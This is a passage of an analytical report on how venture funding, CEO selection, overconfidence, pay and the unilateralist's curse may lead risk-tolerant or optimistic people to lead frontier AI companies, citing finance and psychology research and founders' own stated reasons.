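The most informative case is Good Technology, a maker of security software, because a lawsuit revealed internal documents. In March 2015 the board turned down an offer of $825 million, hoping to go public at a higher price. When the company's results disappointed, one director, whose fund held ordinary shares as well as preferred stock, urged a quick sale. Directors whose funds held preferred stock wanted to wait, and one said he would not sell for less than $1.5 billion. In September the company sold for $425 million, of which ordinary shareholders received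 $40 million. The judge saw evidence that the directors' own interests had led them to take more risk than loyal directors would have, and the parties settled for $52 million.

These stories are a poor sample. Most became famous because something went badly wrong, and there is no comparison group of similar companies without venture investors. The record would also look much the same whether a founder was naturally reckless or was cautious and pushed by investors. Neumann, who controlled WeWork's board, may have needed very little persuading. Broughman and Wansley say that different figures in the numerical example could give different results.

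Better data support the premise that founding a venture-backed company is a bad bet for a cautious person. In *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025) traced about 180,000 founders of American venture-backed companies from 1987 to 2021. They found that 84% received nothing in the end, up from almost three-quarters in Hall and Woodward's older data. Even when a company did well, a founder had a 38% chance of leaving before the payout. A person indifferent to risk would give up as much as $460,000 a year in wages for this gamble. Someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of one, half that of the founder in the example of plans A and B, would give up at most $60,000.

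If Broughman and Wansley are right, founders are more cautious than their investors, and a company can take enormous risks without an unusually bold leader. Giving founders cash early also makes founding a company more attractive to cautious people, so the terms that encourage companies to take risks may weaken the selection for bold founders.

But founders are "cautious" here only with their own money and only compared with a fund that owns 40 companies, so they can still be bolder than most people. The theory also gives no reason to expect founders or investors to be careful about harming outsiders. Broughman and Wansley point out that some harms appear only after the investors have sold their shares, and others are too large for the company to pay for.

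### Do investors also pick bolder founders?

Broughman and Wansley accept that investors prefer founders who tolerate risk. But they argue that an investor who insisted on risk tolerance would miss too many good companies, particularly because most startups have several founders and some of them will be cautious.

The terms of venture funding may filter out very cautious people, who turn the money down, even if investors don't prefer risk-takers. But Hall and Woodward's calculations suggested that those who accept may be richer or more optimistic, without having an unusual appetite for risk.

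When investors explain their choices, they cite the management team and the business but don't mention risk tolerance. Gompers and colleagues found that a venture firm considers roughly 100 companies for each one it funds. The management team was the most important factor for 47% of firms, while 37% put something about the business first, such as its product or market. In the version published in 2020, they call the team only "somewhat more important" than the business. Investors most often wanted ability in a team, followed by industry experience, passion, experience starting companies, and teamwork.

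This is weak evidence that venture investors don't select for boldness. Almost half of the firms said they often make investment decisions by gut feeling, and people who decide that way may not know what influenced them. Californian investors also rated passion nearly as highly as ability, and passion might partly be a willingness to risk everything on one idea.

Studies of how founders present themselves suggest that investors favor confidence and charm. *Do Persuasive Personalities Deliver Subpar Performance?* (Basilico, 2025) summarizes research by Hu and Ma on thousands of recorded pitches. A founder's presentation style affected funding even when the businesses were equally good, and the most persuasive founders did not always build the best companies. A press release on ResponseSource described a study of televised pitches in which charming, self-assured founders were more likely to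 get money, while defensive and aggressive ones often failed even with strong businesses. In a doctoral dissertation, Viashima found that founders whose language sounded more extraverted were 13.5% more likely to receive venture funding, provided their companies met a basic standard.

None of these studies measured risk tolerance, and what they did measure may have more to do with beliefs. A founder on plan B who tells investors "this will probably fail" is right 95% of the time, but will probably sound less convincing than one who sincerely expects to win. Pitching could therefore favor people who underestimate risk, even if it doesn't favor an appetite for risk.

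Selection may also favor overconfidence among the investors. Venture Capital Archive's *Does overconfidence affect venture capital firms' investment?* describes a study by Ben Amor and Kooli in which more overconfident venture firms raised their next fund sooner. Ben Amor and Kooli based their index of overconfidence on past sales and stock-market listings of companies the firms had backed, so it may partly reflect success.

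Investors' priorities also vary by industry. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, healthcare investors valued industry experience far above any other quality in a team, and board control was the term they were least willing to give up. Investors in software and other information technology cared less about control and gave founders friendlier terms. AI companies come from the software industry, so their founders benefited from those terms.

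### Where the AI companies' money came from

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Donors get no financial return, so the arithmetic of a venture fund doesn't apply to them. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that took money from Microsoft and others and limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. That limit would not reduce plan B's prize of 50 times. OpenAI has since dropped the limit. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026).

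Anthropic's funding looks more like ordinary venture capital, at least at first. FTX bought a stake of about 8% in 2021, and its bankruptcy estate sold that stake in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. In March 2025 the venture firm Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round that valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In May 2026 investors including the venture firm Sequoia put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Singapore's sovereign fund, GIC, helped lead that round, according to anthropic-stock.pages.dev. The valuation had risen almost sixteenfold in under 15 months, the kind of gain venture funds depend on.

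Large technology companies supplied much of the rest. By Augment's count, Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, part of which depends on milestones. Google has committed up to $40 billion, with $30 billion dependent on performance targets, according to anthropic-stock.pages.dev. Fortune (2026) reported that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, with a contractual limit on its stake, and cited estimates that put Amazon's share in the mid-to-high teens. Google's stake gave it no voting control as of early 2025, according to Allocations.

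Anthropic then chose the Nasdaq for its initial public offering, which it planned for mid-November 2026, according to Forge Global's *Anthropic Upcoming IPO*.

Liang's hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's launch, so he was in effect both founder and investor. He kept control when outsiders invested later.

The theory of cautious founders and eager investors fits this history only in part. It fits Anthropic's earlier rounds best, when venture firms could still hope for enormous multiples. Someone who invested at $965 billion would need the company to be worth about $48 trillion to make 50 times their money, which is more than the American economy produces in a year. Investors at that valuation have less to gain from wild gambles and a great deal to lose if the company fails. Amazon and Google also have another reason to invest. They sell Anthropic computing power, so they profit when it grows even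 if their shares never return 50 times the investment.

The founders also fit the theory imperfectly. It assumes a founder whose wealth is tied up in one company and who needs persuading to gamble with it. Early cash or a soft landing would have meant little to Musk or Liang, who were already rich. Altman had publicly argued against one of the strategies Broughman and Wansley attribute to venture investors. In 2015, while running the startup incubator Y Combinator, he criticized startups that lose money on every customer without a plausible way to stop.

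Two features of the theory do carry over. Funding that depends on milestones works like the stages of a venture deal, and if the milestones are commercial, it rewards a company for moving fast. AI developers also need so much capital that they can't displease investors for long. Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025, according to Forge Global. A net loss can include accounting charges as well as cash spent, but a company with losses on that scale will usually have to raise money again, and even investors without votes can decline to take part in the next round.

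The theory is less able to explain OpenAI, which was first funded by donors, and DeepSeek, which was funded by a hedge fund. Both set out to build extremely capable AI before any venture fund could have pushed them to, so their founders must have had other reasons. These two cases suggest that the race could have started without venture capital, though venture capital may have increased its speed and scale.

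Public shareholders are a newer influence. Like the institutions behind a venture fund, they can spread their money over many companies, so one company's failure costs most of them little. They can also sell within a day if growth disappoints. How much pressure that puts on a chief executive depends on how the board sets their pay and who can fire them.

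## How companies choose and keep chief executives

A company's board of directors normally appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Directors look for people with excellent results, which can lead them to appoint someone who takes large risks even if none of them wants to.

### Promotion by results

Suppose 100 equally able managers compete for the top job. Eighty of them run their divisions cautiously, and their results follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 20 take gambles that leave the average unchanged but raise the standard deviation to 2. The board considers anyone whose result is above 3.

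A cautious manager has about a 0.135% chance of scoring above 3, and a gambler has a 6.7% chance. On average, 0.11 cautious managers and 1.34 gamblers score above 3, so about 93% of the people who do are gamblers. If the board promotes the top scorer, it picks a gambler about 88% of the time. Gamblers are just as common among people who score below −3, but the board doesn't consider those people for the job.

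The figure of 93% depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Version of the example | Gamblers among those who clear the bar |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 93% |
| The bar is 1 instead of 3 | 33% |
| Gambling costs one point on average | 81% |
| Ability also varies, with a standard deviation of 2 | 45% |
| Ability varies in the same way, and the board averages four years of results | 28% |

In the last two versions, the bar is set so that the same number of people pass as in the first. Gamblers dominate when the bar is high and when luck matters more than ability. This also depends on directors judging managers by their results without asking how much risk produced them. If directors could see the gambles, they could discount the scores.

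A long record helps to expose these gamblers because their luck averages out, but it does little to expose a manager who runs a small risk of disaster. Suppose a manager saves money by skipping safety tests, which creates a 1% chance of disaster each year. After ten years, about 90% of such managers have had no disaster, and their savings look like skill. The risk of an AI catastrophe is similar, since it may leave little trace in a company's results until the catastrophe happens.

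Managers who win this way need not enjoy risk. In Goel and Thakor's model, from *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (2008), a board that wants only to maximize the company's value is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one, although the overconfident manager sometimes makes investments that destroy value. Li explains the mechanism in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*. When overconfident, rational and diffident managers compete to replace a retiring chief executive, the overconfident ones take more risk than they realize, so one of them often gets the best result. Such a winner underestimates risk but may be no more willing than anyone else to accept it knowingly.

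### Why a board may want some overconfidence

In Goel and Thakor's model, a chief executive whose wealth and reputation depend on one company may turn down risky projects that would be good for shareholders. Some overconfidence offsets that caution, so the board has good reason to choose a chief executive who is somewhat overconfident. Too much overconfidence does harm, partly because overconfident chief executives gather too little information. The board therefore fires chief executives who are far too confident as well as those who are far too timid.

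If real boards behave like this, the most overconfident leaders do not last. But a board that serves shareholders will tolerate overconfidence as long as it doesn't cost shareholders money. Harm to outsiders affects the board's decision only if it also hurts the company, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

A newer theory concerns overprecision, the error of being too sure of what one knows. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) considers an organization that leaves a decision to someone with private information but somewhat different goals. Suppose a manager sees market data suggesting that spending should rise by $100 million, but the data are unreliable, so the best estimate is $40 million. The manager dislikes change and makes only half the increase they think is right, so spending rises by $20 million. A second manager dislikes change just as much but trusts the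 data twice as much as is warranted. This manager thinks $80 million is right and raises spending by $40 million, which is the amount the organization wanted.

In Espitia's model, recklessness itself is not an advantage. The second manager would react just as strongly to signs of danger, and an organization that expects its employees to overreact does better with underconfident ones. The model applies to chief executives only if directors expect a well-calibrated one to respond too slowly, which they might in a fast-moving industry such as AI.

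### What stock options reveal

Chief executives rarely take psychological tests, so economists look for overconfidence in how executives handle their own money. Malmendier and Tate introduced the most common method in 2005, used it again in 2008, and described it in *Behavioral CEOs* (2015).

Stock options give an executive the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. If the fixed price is $100 and the shares trade at $140, the executive can buy at $100, sell at $140 and keep the difference. Executives typically have to wait up to four years before they can use all the options in a grant, and the options expire after ten. They cannot sell the options or bet against their company's shares.

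Cautious chief executives have a strong reason to exercise their stock options early, because their jobs and much of their wealth already depend on the same company. Malmendier and Tate call chief executives overconfident if they ever kept an option into its final year when the shares were trading at least 40% above the exercise price. They took the 40% from a model in which a person with two-thirds of their wealth in the company's shares and a coefficient of relative risk aversion of three would have exercised the option earlier.

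A chief executive who waits may overrate the company's prospects, know something good about it that investors don't, or not mind the risk. Inside knowledge is not a convincing explanation. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) notes that Malmendier and Tate found no evidence that the executives who waited did better than they would have by investing in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A taste for risk is harder to exclude. If someone waits because they don't mind risk, the test wrongly classifies them as seeing little risk.

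The share of chief executives who count as overconfident also varies with the data. It was around 20% at large American companies between 1980 and 1994, and around 40% in later data up to 2012. Part of the increase may have come from companies granting far more options from the mid-1990s on, because the test can identify only people who hold valuable options. Malmendier and Tate also suggest that years of rising share prices may have made executives overconfident. Their two sources for the later period should have given identical answers, but the correlation between them was only 0.56.

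### What overconfident chief executives do

In Malmendier and Tate's theory, overconfident chief executives believe that investors undervalue their company, so selling new shares looks like a bad deal to them. They overinvest when the company has plenty of its own cash and hold back when they would have to raise money from outside. In the data, investment does follow cash flow more closely at companies whose chief executives counted as overconfident on the option test.

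This theory can apply to AI developers even though they raise enormous sums from outsiders, because it is about money that seems cheap to the chief executive. After a rise in valuation like Anthropic's, even an overconfident founder may think that investors are paying a fair price for shares, and then little limits the company's spending.

Malmendier and Tate also found that overconfident chief executives were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value, particularly acquisitions of companies in other lines of business. Famous failures are poor evidence of this, because people tend to see hubris only after a deal has failed. When the internet company AOL merged with Time Warner in 2000, commentators praised the fit between the companies. After the merged company had written off $54 billion, they blamed the hubris of AOL's head, Steve Case. The option test avoids this hindsight bias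 because it doesn't depend on how an acquisition turned out.

The findings on innovation are more favorable to overconfident chief executives. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) examined American companies from 1993 to 2003, and judged overconfidence from stock options and from how the press described each chief executive. Companies with overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and spent more on research. They also obtained more patents, and other patents cited theirs more often, even in comparison with companies that spent the same amount on research. An earlier version of the paper reported that this advantage appeared only in innovative industries. Companies with overconfident chief executives also had larger swings in share price, but not lower sales or profitability.

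Shareholders in an innovative industry may have little reason to avoid overconfident leaders. Li found a disproportionate number of overconfident leaders in such industries, as we would expect if boards chose them where they are most useful. But overconfident people may also prefer those industries. Share prices there may also rise more, which would leave more executives with the valuable options that the test for overconfidence requires.

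### Overconfidence or lower ability?

Kaplan and colleagues raised the main challenge to this research. They obtained assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs, most from between 2001 and 2012. The consulting firm ghSMART had interviewed each candidate for about four hours, starting with childhood, and rated them on 30 characteristics. Kaplan and colleagues then traced the candidates' careers and found 67 who became chief executives of listed companies. Nine of the 67 counted as overconfident by the option test.

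These nine had lower ratings than the others for analytical skill, creativity, work ethic, calm under pressure, listening and openness to criticism, among other qualities. They also scored lower on a measure of general ability that Kaplan and colleagues built from the ratings.

Lower ability could lead executives to hold options too long in two ways. Some may fail to work out when to cash in, in which case the test doesn't detect overconfidence. Others may overrate themselves because they lack the skill to notice their own mistakes. The test does detect overconfidence in this second group, but their bad investments might still result from low ability.

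Kaplan and colleagues therefore took ability into account and found that the option test still predicted how companies invest. Investment followed cash flow more closely at companies run by less able chief executives, but also at companies whose chief executives had failed the option test, whatever their ability. The test therefore probably detects overconfidence, mixed with something else. This result is fragile because the crucial group had only nine people. A looser version of the test, which counts anyone still holding usable options once the shares are 67% above the exercise price, classified 25 of the 67 chief executives as overconfident.

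The check covered only the link between investment and cash flow, so the findings on acquisitions and innovation are less certain. Low ratings for creativity are also hard to reconcile with more and better patents, unless the chief executives get those patents by backing other people's risky research.

Earlier work with the same assessments shows more directly what companies look for. The chief executives they hired had higher general ability than the finance chiefs, and leaned more toward charisma, speed and strategic thinking and less toward analysis and attention to detail. Among the 28 chief executives with published profit forecasts, those whose forecasts turned out too high tended to be more charismatic and less able. Boards that choose a chief executive for charisma may therefore also get an optimist without intending to.

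### Chief executives and the public

Boards might still end up with leaders whose attitude to risk is ordinary. For *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions* (2013), Graham, Harvey and Puri gave psychological tests to senior executives of public and private companies in the United States and abroad. They compared the answers with existing results for the general population, limiting the comparison of risk tolerance to people of similar age.

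Three researchers at the Fuqua School of Business found that American chief executives were much more tolerant of risk and much more optimistic than the public. Their tests drew about 3,000 responses, according to the school. About 80% of American chief executives were "very optimistic", compared with 65% of finance chiefs. Only 5% of finance chiefs thought they were more optimistic than their own chief executive.

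This is the most direct evidence that the people who run companies tolerate more risk than everyone else and probably see less of it. But the choices in the survey were hypothetical, the executives who replied may not be typical, and some may have given the answers they thought a chief executive should give. Graham and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether bold people become chief executives or the job makes people bold. More risk-tolerant chief executives tended to run faster-growing companies and make more acquisitions, but that may be because bold leaders choose such companies or are chosen by them.

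Chief executives may not be unusually overprecise. *Managerial miscalibration* (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns from finance executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. Moore and Healy noted, however, that ordinary people also give ranges that are far too narrow.

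An experiment with real money found smaller differences. For *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?*, List and Mason (2009) recruited 29 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills at an industry conference and 101 students at the University of Costa Rica. The chief executives first earned at least $100 each in other experiments, and the students at least $10. They then chose one gamble from each of 40 pairs, in which they could lose money but not win any. A chief executive could lose $80, $30 or nothing, and a student a tenth as much. The worst loss was usually unlikely, because List and Mason were interested in rare disasters.

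The two groups chose slightly differently. Over part of the range, chief executives accepted a higher chance of the worst loss in exchange for a better chance of losing nothing, but they became more averse to risk as extreme outcomes became more likely. When List and Mason calculated how much a typical member of each group would pay to make the worst loss less likely, they found no discernible difference. For example, both would pay about $1.35 to replace a 5% chance of losing $80 with a 2.5% chance of losing $80 and a 2.5% chance of losing $30. That change saves $1.25 on average, so both groups were slightly cautious.

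A gamble with a rare, large loss resembles a catastrophe more closely than a question about doubling one's salary does. But $80 is trivial to a chief executive, the sample was small, and the heads of coffee mills may not resemble the heads of large technology companies. Participants were also risking their own money rather than other people's lives.

### Founders and professional CEOs

Most leaders of AI companies founded their companies, so they never won a promotion contest. In *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) compared founders with professional CEOs in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies that leaves out the smallest. They used four measures of overconfidence: the tone of the CEOs' tweets, their tone on earnings calls, the accuracy of their profit forecasts, and when they cashed in their stock options.

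Founders appeared more confident than other chief executives. They used more optimistic language, more often forecast higher profits than their companies went on to earn, and handled their stock options as if investors undervalued their companies. Investors did not seem to allow for this bias.

The profit forecasts are the most convincing of these measures, because anyone can check a forecast against the result. Cheerful tweets may be salesmanship, and founders may keep their stock options because they are attached to the company. The comparison also includes only founders who still ran a large listed company, so it leaves out those whose optimism had ruined their companies.

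Lee and colleagues measured overconfidence, not risk tolerance. Their finding fits with the evidence that founders differed only slightly from managers in appetite for risk but often seemed too sure of success. It suggests that a professional CEO who replaced an AI company's founder might see the dangers more clearly, but would still come from a group that is bolder and more optimistic than the public.

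The founder's influence may also continue after the founder leaves. Pan, Siegel and Wang (2017), in *Corporate Risk Culture*, found that leaders of the same company tend to share an attitude to risk, and that this similarity persists over time. It arises because companies select leaders with similar preferences, and it originates in the founders' attitudes. A successor whom the founder hired and trained may therefore do little to change the company's attitude to risk.

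### What the job pays for

Once someone has the job, their pay can encourage them to take risks whatever their character. Suppose an executive holds a million options to buy shares at $100. Under a safe plan, the share price will be $110. Under a risky plan, it will be either $60 or $140, with equal probability. Shareholders are better off with the safe plan, because the risky one gives an average price of only $100. But the options pay $10 million under the safe plan and an average of $20 million under the risky one, because the executive makes $40 million if the price is $140 and can let the options expire at no loss if it is $60.

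As in the founder's bet, wealth alone can determine whether an executive with options chooses the risky plan. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two, as in the earlier examples, an executive with $5 million of other wealth values the risky payout at only $4 million and chooses the safe plan. One with $100 million values it at about $16.7 million and chooses the risky plan.

Lefebvre and Vieider (2011) tested the effect of pay in experiments where the more volatile investment always had the lower average return. Participants with option-based pay took more risk than was good for shareholders, and so did participants whose pay simply rose and fell with the value of the shares. The second result is surprising because a cautious person with that kind of pay has no reason to choose an investment that is riskier and returns less on average.

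Lefebvre and Vieider think such people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point and give too much weight to small probabilities. In *Skewness seeking*, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2014) similarly found that students and experienced executives both made riskier choices when a lottery offered a small chance of a large gain. Being the first to build a far more capable AI system might look like that kind of lottery.

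Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate the effect of pay on risk-taking from the effect of who is chosen as leader. Graham and colleagues found that risk-averse chief executives received more of their pay as salary and less as bonuses, shares and options. Kaplan and colleagues cite evidence that overconfident chief executives receive more options, perhaps because they overvalue the options. If bold people receive riskier pay, a link between such pay and risk-taking doesn't prove that the pay caused the risk-taking.

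Cain and McKeon used a private pilot's license as a sign that a chief executive likes risk. They found that chief executives' personal risk tolerance affected how much risk their companies took, beyond what pay could explain, so character and pay both seem to matter.

Founders of AI companies usually own large stakes, so options matter less to them than to a hired manager.

### What power does to judgment

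Power itself may make people more optimistic. In *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006), Anderson and Galinsky reported that people who felt powerful saw less danger in risky choices and were more willing to make them. The change in perceived risk seemed to explain the change in behavior. If that is right, a leader's *p* could fall after they take the job, even if their threshold stayed the same.

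Some of this evidence comes from experiments that briefly made people feel powerful, for example by having them remember a time when they had power over someone. Psychologists have had trouble reproducing the effects of many such prompts. Even a reliable effect lasting a few minutes would not show what years in charge of a company do to a person. And a leader who fears losing power may become more careful.

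Power could affect judgment less directly, by changing how leaders treat advice. Kaplan and colleagues cite work by Tost and others (2012) in which feeling powerful made people more confident and led them to discount advice. This could matter a great deal in an AI company, where a chief executive depends on safety researchers to learn about dangers that don't appear in the financial results.

Power probably doesn't explain the whole difference, however. ghSMART usually assessed candidates before they became chief executives, and those who later failed the option test were already worse listeners and less open to criticism. About a third of the candidates had run a listed company before, though, so that experience could have changed them before they were assessed.

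## Who chooses to build a technology they think is dangerous

In every industry, founders, investors and boards influence who leads companies. In AI, who leads also depends on who is willing to build the technology, because many of the people who could build the most capable systems think those systems might kill everyone. Some of them never start or join a company that builds such systems, and others join one and later leave.

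Departures can change a company's outlook even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 40% and 60%, which averages about 18%. If the two most worried resign, the average among the other eight is about 10%.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who truly understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that those who did start them had found a way to convince themselves that everything would be fine. On this account, the leaders are about as optimistic as other startup chief executives and no more reckless, but their failures could do far more damage.

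The claim is partly circular. If starting an AI company counts as proof that a person did not understand the threat, no founder can be a counterexample. But a simple model shows how such a filter could work without anyone deceiving themselves.

### When the most optimistic party decides

When any one of several parties can do something that affects everybody, the party with the most optimistic estimate of the outcome decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and illustrates it with the case of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became the country's most hated pest.

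Suppose a project's true value, counting everyone's gains and losses, is −1, so nobody should do it. Each party estimates this value with a normally distributed error (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. The chance that a single party goes ahead is 16%, because its error must be above 1. If five parties decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. With eight parties, that chance is 75%.

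Nobody in this example likes risk or stands to profit, and the estimates are right on average. But the parties that go ahead have overestimated the project by about 1.5, so they believe it is worth about 0.5.

The same arithmetic applies if people agree about the danger but differ in how much of it they will accept. The person who will accept the most danger then decides the outcome. If people differ in both respects, the filter acts mostly on whichever varies more. For example, if beliefs about the danger account for four-fifths of the variance in people's verdicts and risk tolerance accounts for the rest, then 1.2 of the 1.5 by which the builders exceed the average verdict comes from more optimistic beliefs and 0.3 comes from greater risk tolerance.

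For AI, beliefs about the danger probably vary more than risk tolerance does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, and a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, that put it at 75% if companies develop AI at full speed. These are not estimates of quite the same event, but they differ far more than founders and other people seem to differ in risk tolerance.

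The five parties' errors may be correlated, however, because AI researchers read the same papers and often trained in the same laboratories. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 58% to 41%. If all of it is shared, the five make the same decision, and the chance falls to 16%.

Pooling judgments would help more. If the five parties averaged their independent estimates and acted on the result, they would go ahead only 1.3% of the time, and a majority vote would approve the project about 3% of the time. Neither method helps if everyone makes the same error.

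Parties that cannot talk to one another can require a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that, when projects are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold is 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of four parties starts our harmful project falls from about 50% to 9%, but all four will sometimes turn down a good one.

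A party could also wait and treat the others' inaction as evidence, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains. Its decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably all think the project is a bad idea, so it should doubt its own judgment. But if every party reasons this way and holds back whatever its own impression, their inaction isn't evidence of anything. To avoid this, each party with a favorable impression can act only some of the time, which is about 15% of the time in a group of 15 whose impressions are right 75% of the time. If the project is harmful, the group then has about a 43% chance of carrying it out, compared with 99% if everyone trusts their own impression and less than 2% if they hold a majority vote.

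Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among parties able to carry out a project leaves out those who could have gained that ability but decided long ago that the project was a bad idea. A vote among the heads of today's AI companies would have this flaw.

Some people think the curse does more good than harm. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to defer to the group, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that concession. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful corrective. The second explanation gives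 AI builders little justification for going ahead, since investors reward those who do. Mostly good results in the past are also weak evidence that an action is safe when a single failure could be final.

### Worried founders

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about AI more than most people did. Shortly before OpenAI began, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These cases are hard to explain by the curse alone, because then the people who build AI would be those who worry about it least.

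*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the founders' emails that a lawsuit between Musk and Altman later made public. On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, Altman thought it would be good for "someone other than Google", which already owned DeepMind, to build it first.

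The plans that followed included precautions. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and proposed that researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

These private messages are better evidence of motive than a press release. But Altman was seeking support from a rich man who feared AI, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

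Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the published copy warned Musk that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk, because publishing AI research would not make AI safe. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The founders had heard an early version of the objection, and they changed their plans for publishing research but still planned to build AI.

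They felt competitive pressure almost at once. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, and he called for urgency and better pay to attract the best researchers. In a September 2017 email in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. But they had come to fear that Musk might do the same.

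Anthropic's founders made a similar argument six years after Altman's email. They started the company because they expected AI to have an enormous impact and were not confident it would go well, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet", on the premise that powerful AI may be coming regardless.

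Anthropic's chief executive gives the fullest explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed but depends on who builds it and how, so a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. It can publish safety methods, attract talented people and put pressure on rivals to copy its practices. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

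Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), his case for building AI includes a second fear, that abstaining would leave it to authoritarian powers.

Some people who build AI despite thinking it dangerous don't claim to be more careful than others. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Musk explaining in 2025 that he stopped holding back on AI because it was happening anyway and he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

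### How fear can become a reason to build

The rule from the start of the report makes these arguments precise. With *p* as the risk of going ahead, *q* as the risk of staying out, *B* as the gain and *L* as the loss, going ahead is better if

(1 − *p*)*B* + (*q* − *p*)*L* > 0.

Musk's remark corresponds to *q* = *p*, where the danger is the same whether or not he builds. The loss then drops out of the calculation, and anyone with something to gain goes ahead unless catastrophe is certain. Altman's and Amodei's arguments correspond to *q* > *p*, where the world is safer if they take part. A larger *L* then makes going ahead more attractive, so someone who dreads a catastrophe has more reason to build than someone who hardly cares, and doesn't need an appetite for risk to do it.

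*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this logic as a race between two players who are indifferent to risk. Suppose deploying AGI costs 10, and the AGI has a 60% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first player to deploy gains 100 and the other gets nothing. If it is not, each player loses 200.

| What a player does | Expected result if a catastrophe costs each player 200 | If it costs each player 2,000 |
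| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploys first | −30 | −750 |
| Lets the rival deploy | −80 | −800 |
| Holds back, and so does the rival | 0 | 0 |

A player who expects the rival to deploy is 50 better off deploying first, even though the expected result is a loss. Making the catastrophe ten times worse does not change that difference, because both players suffer the catastrophe no matter who causes it. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that does not attack can expect to survive if its enemy also holds back.

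Now suppose each player believes that the rival's AGI would have only a 50% chance of being safe. The expected result of letting the rival deploy is then −100 in the milder case and −1,000 in the worse one. The advantage of deploying first grows from 50 to 70 in the milder case and to 250 in the worse one. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium", and calls the situation a trap because both players can believe this about each other, though at most one of them can be right.

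Tan's result depends on each player expecting the rival to deploy. In the table, a player who trusts the rival to hold back should also hold back. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which such restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan's result also depends on the first player receiving nearly all the value. If the second player received 45% of the value in the original example, each would rather let the other go first.

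Tan applies the trap to Amodei, Musk and Altman, but this is too simple for Amodei, who says his strategy is to set an example rather than to deploy first. Several companies can truthfully claim to be safer than the most careless one, but that isn't enough to make the world safer. Suppose an existing company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a more careful newcomer has a 6% chance. If each is equally likely to finish first, the newcomer's arrival lowers the risk to 8%. But if competition makes both hurry, adding three percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk rises to 11%.

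OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk presented xAI as a corrective to both OpenAI and Google. The belief that others will build AI anyway is much better founded in 2026 than it was in 2015, partly because people who held it founded new AI companies.

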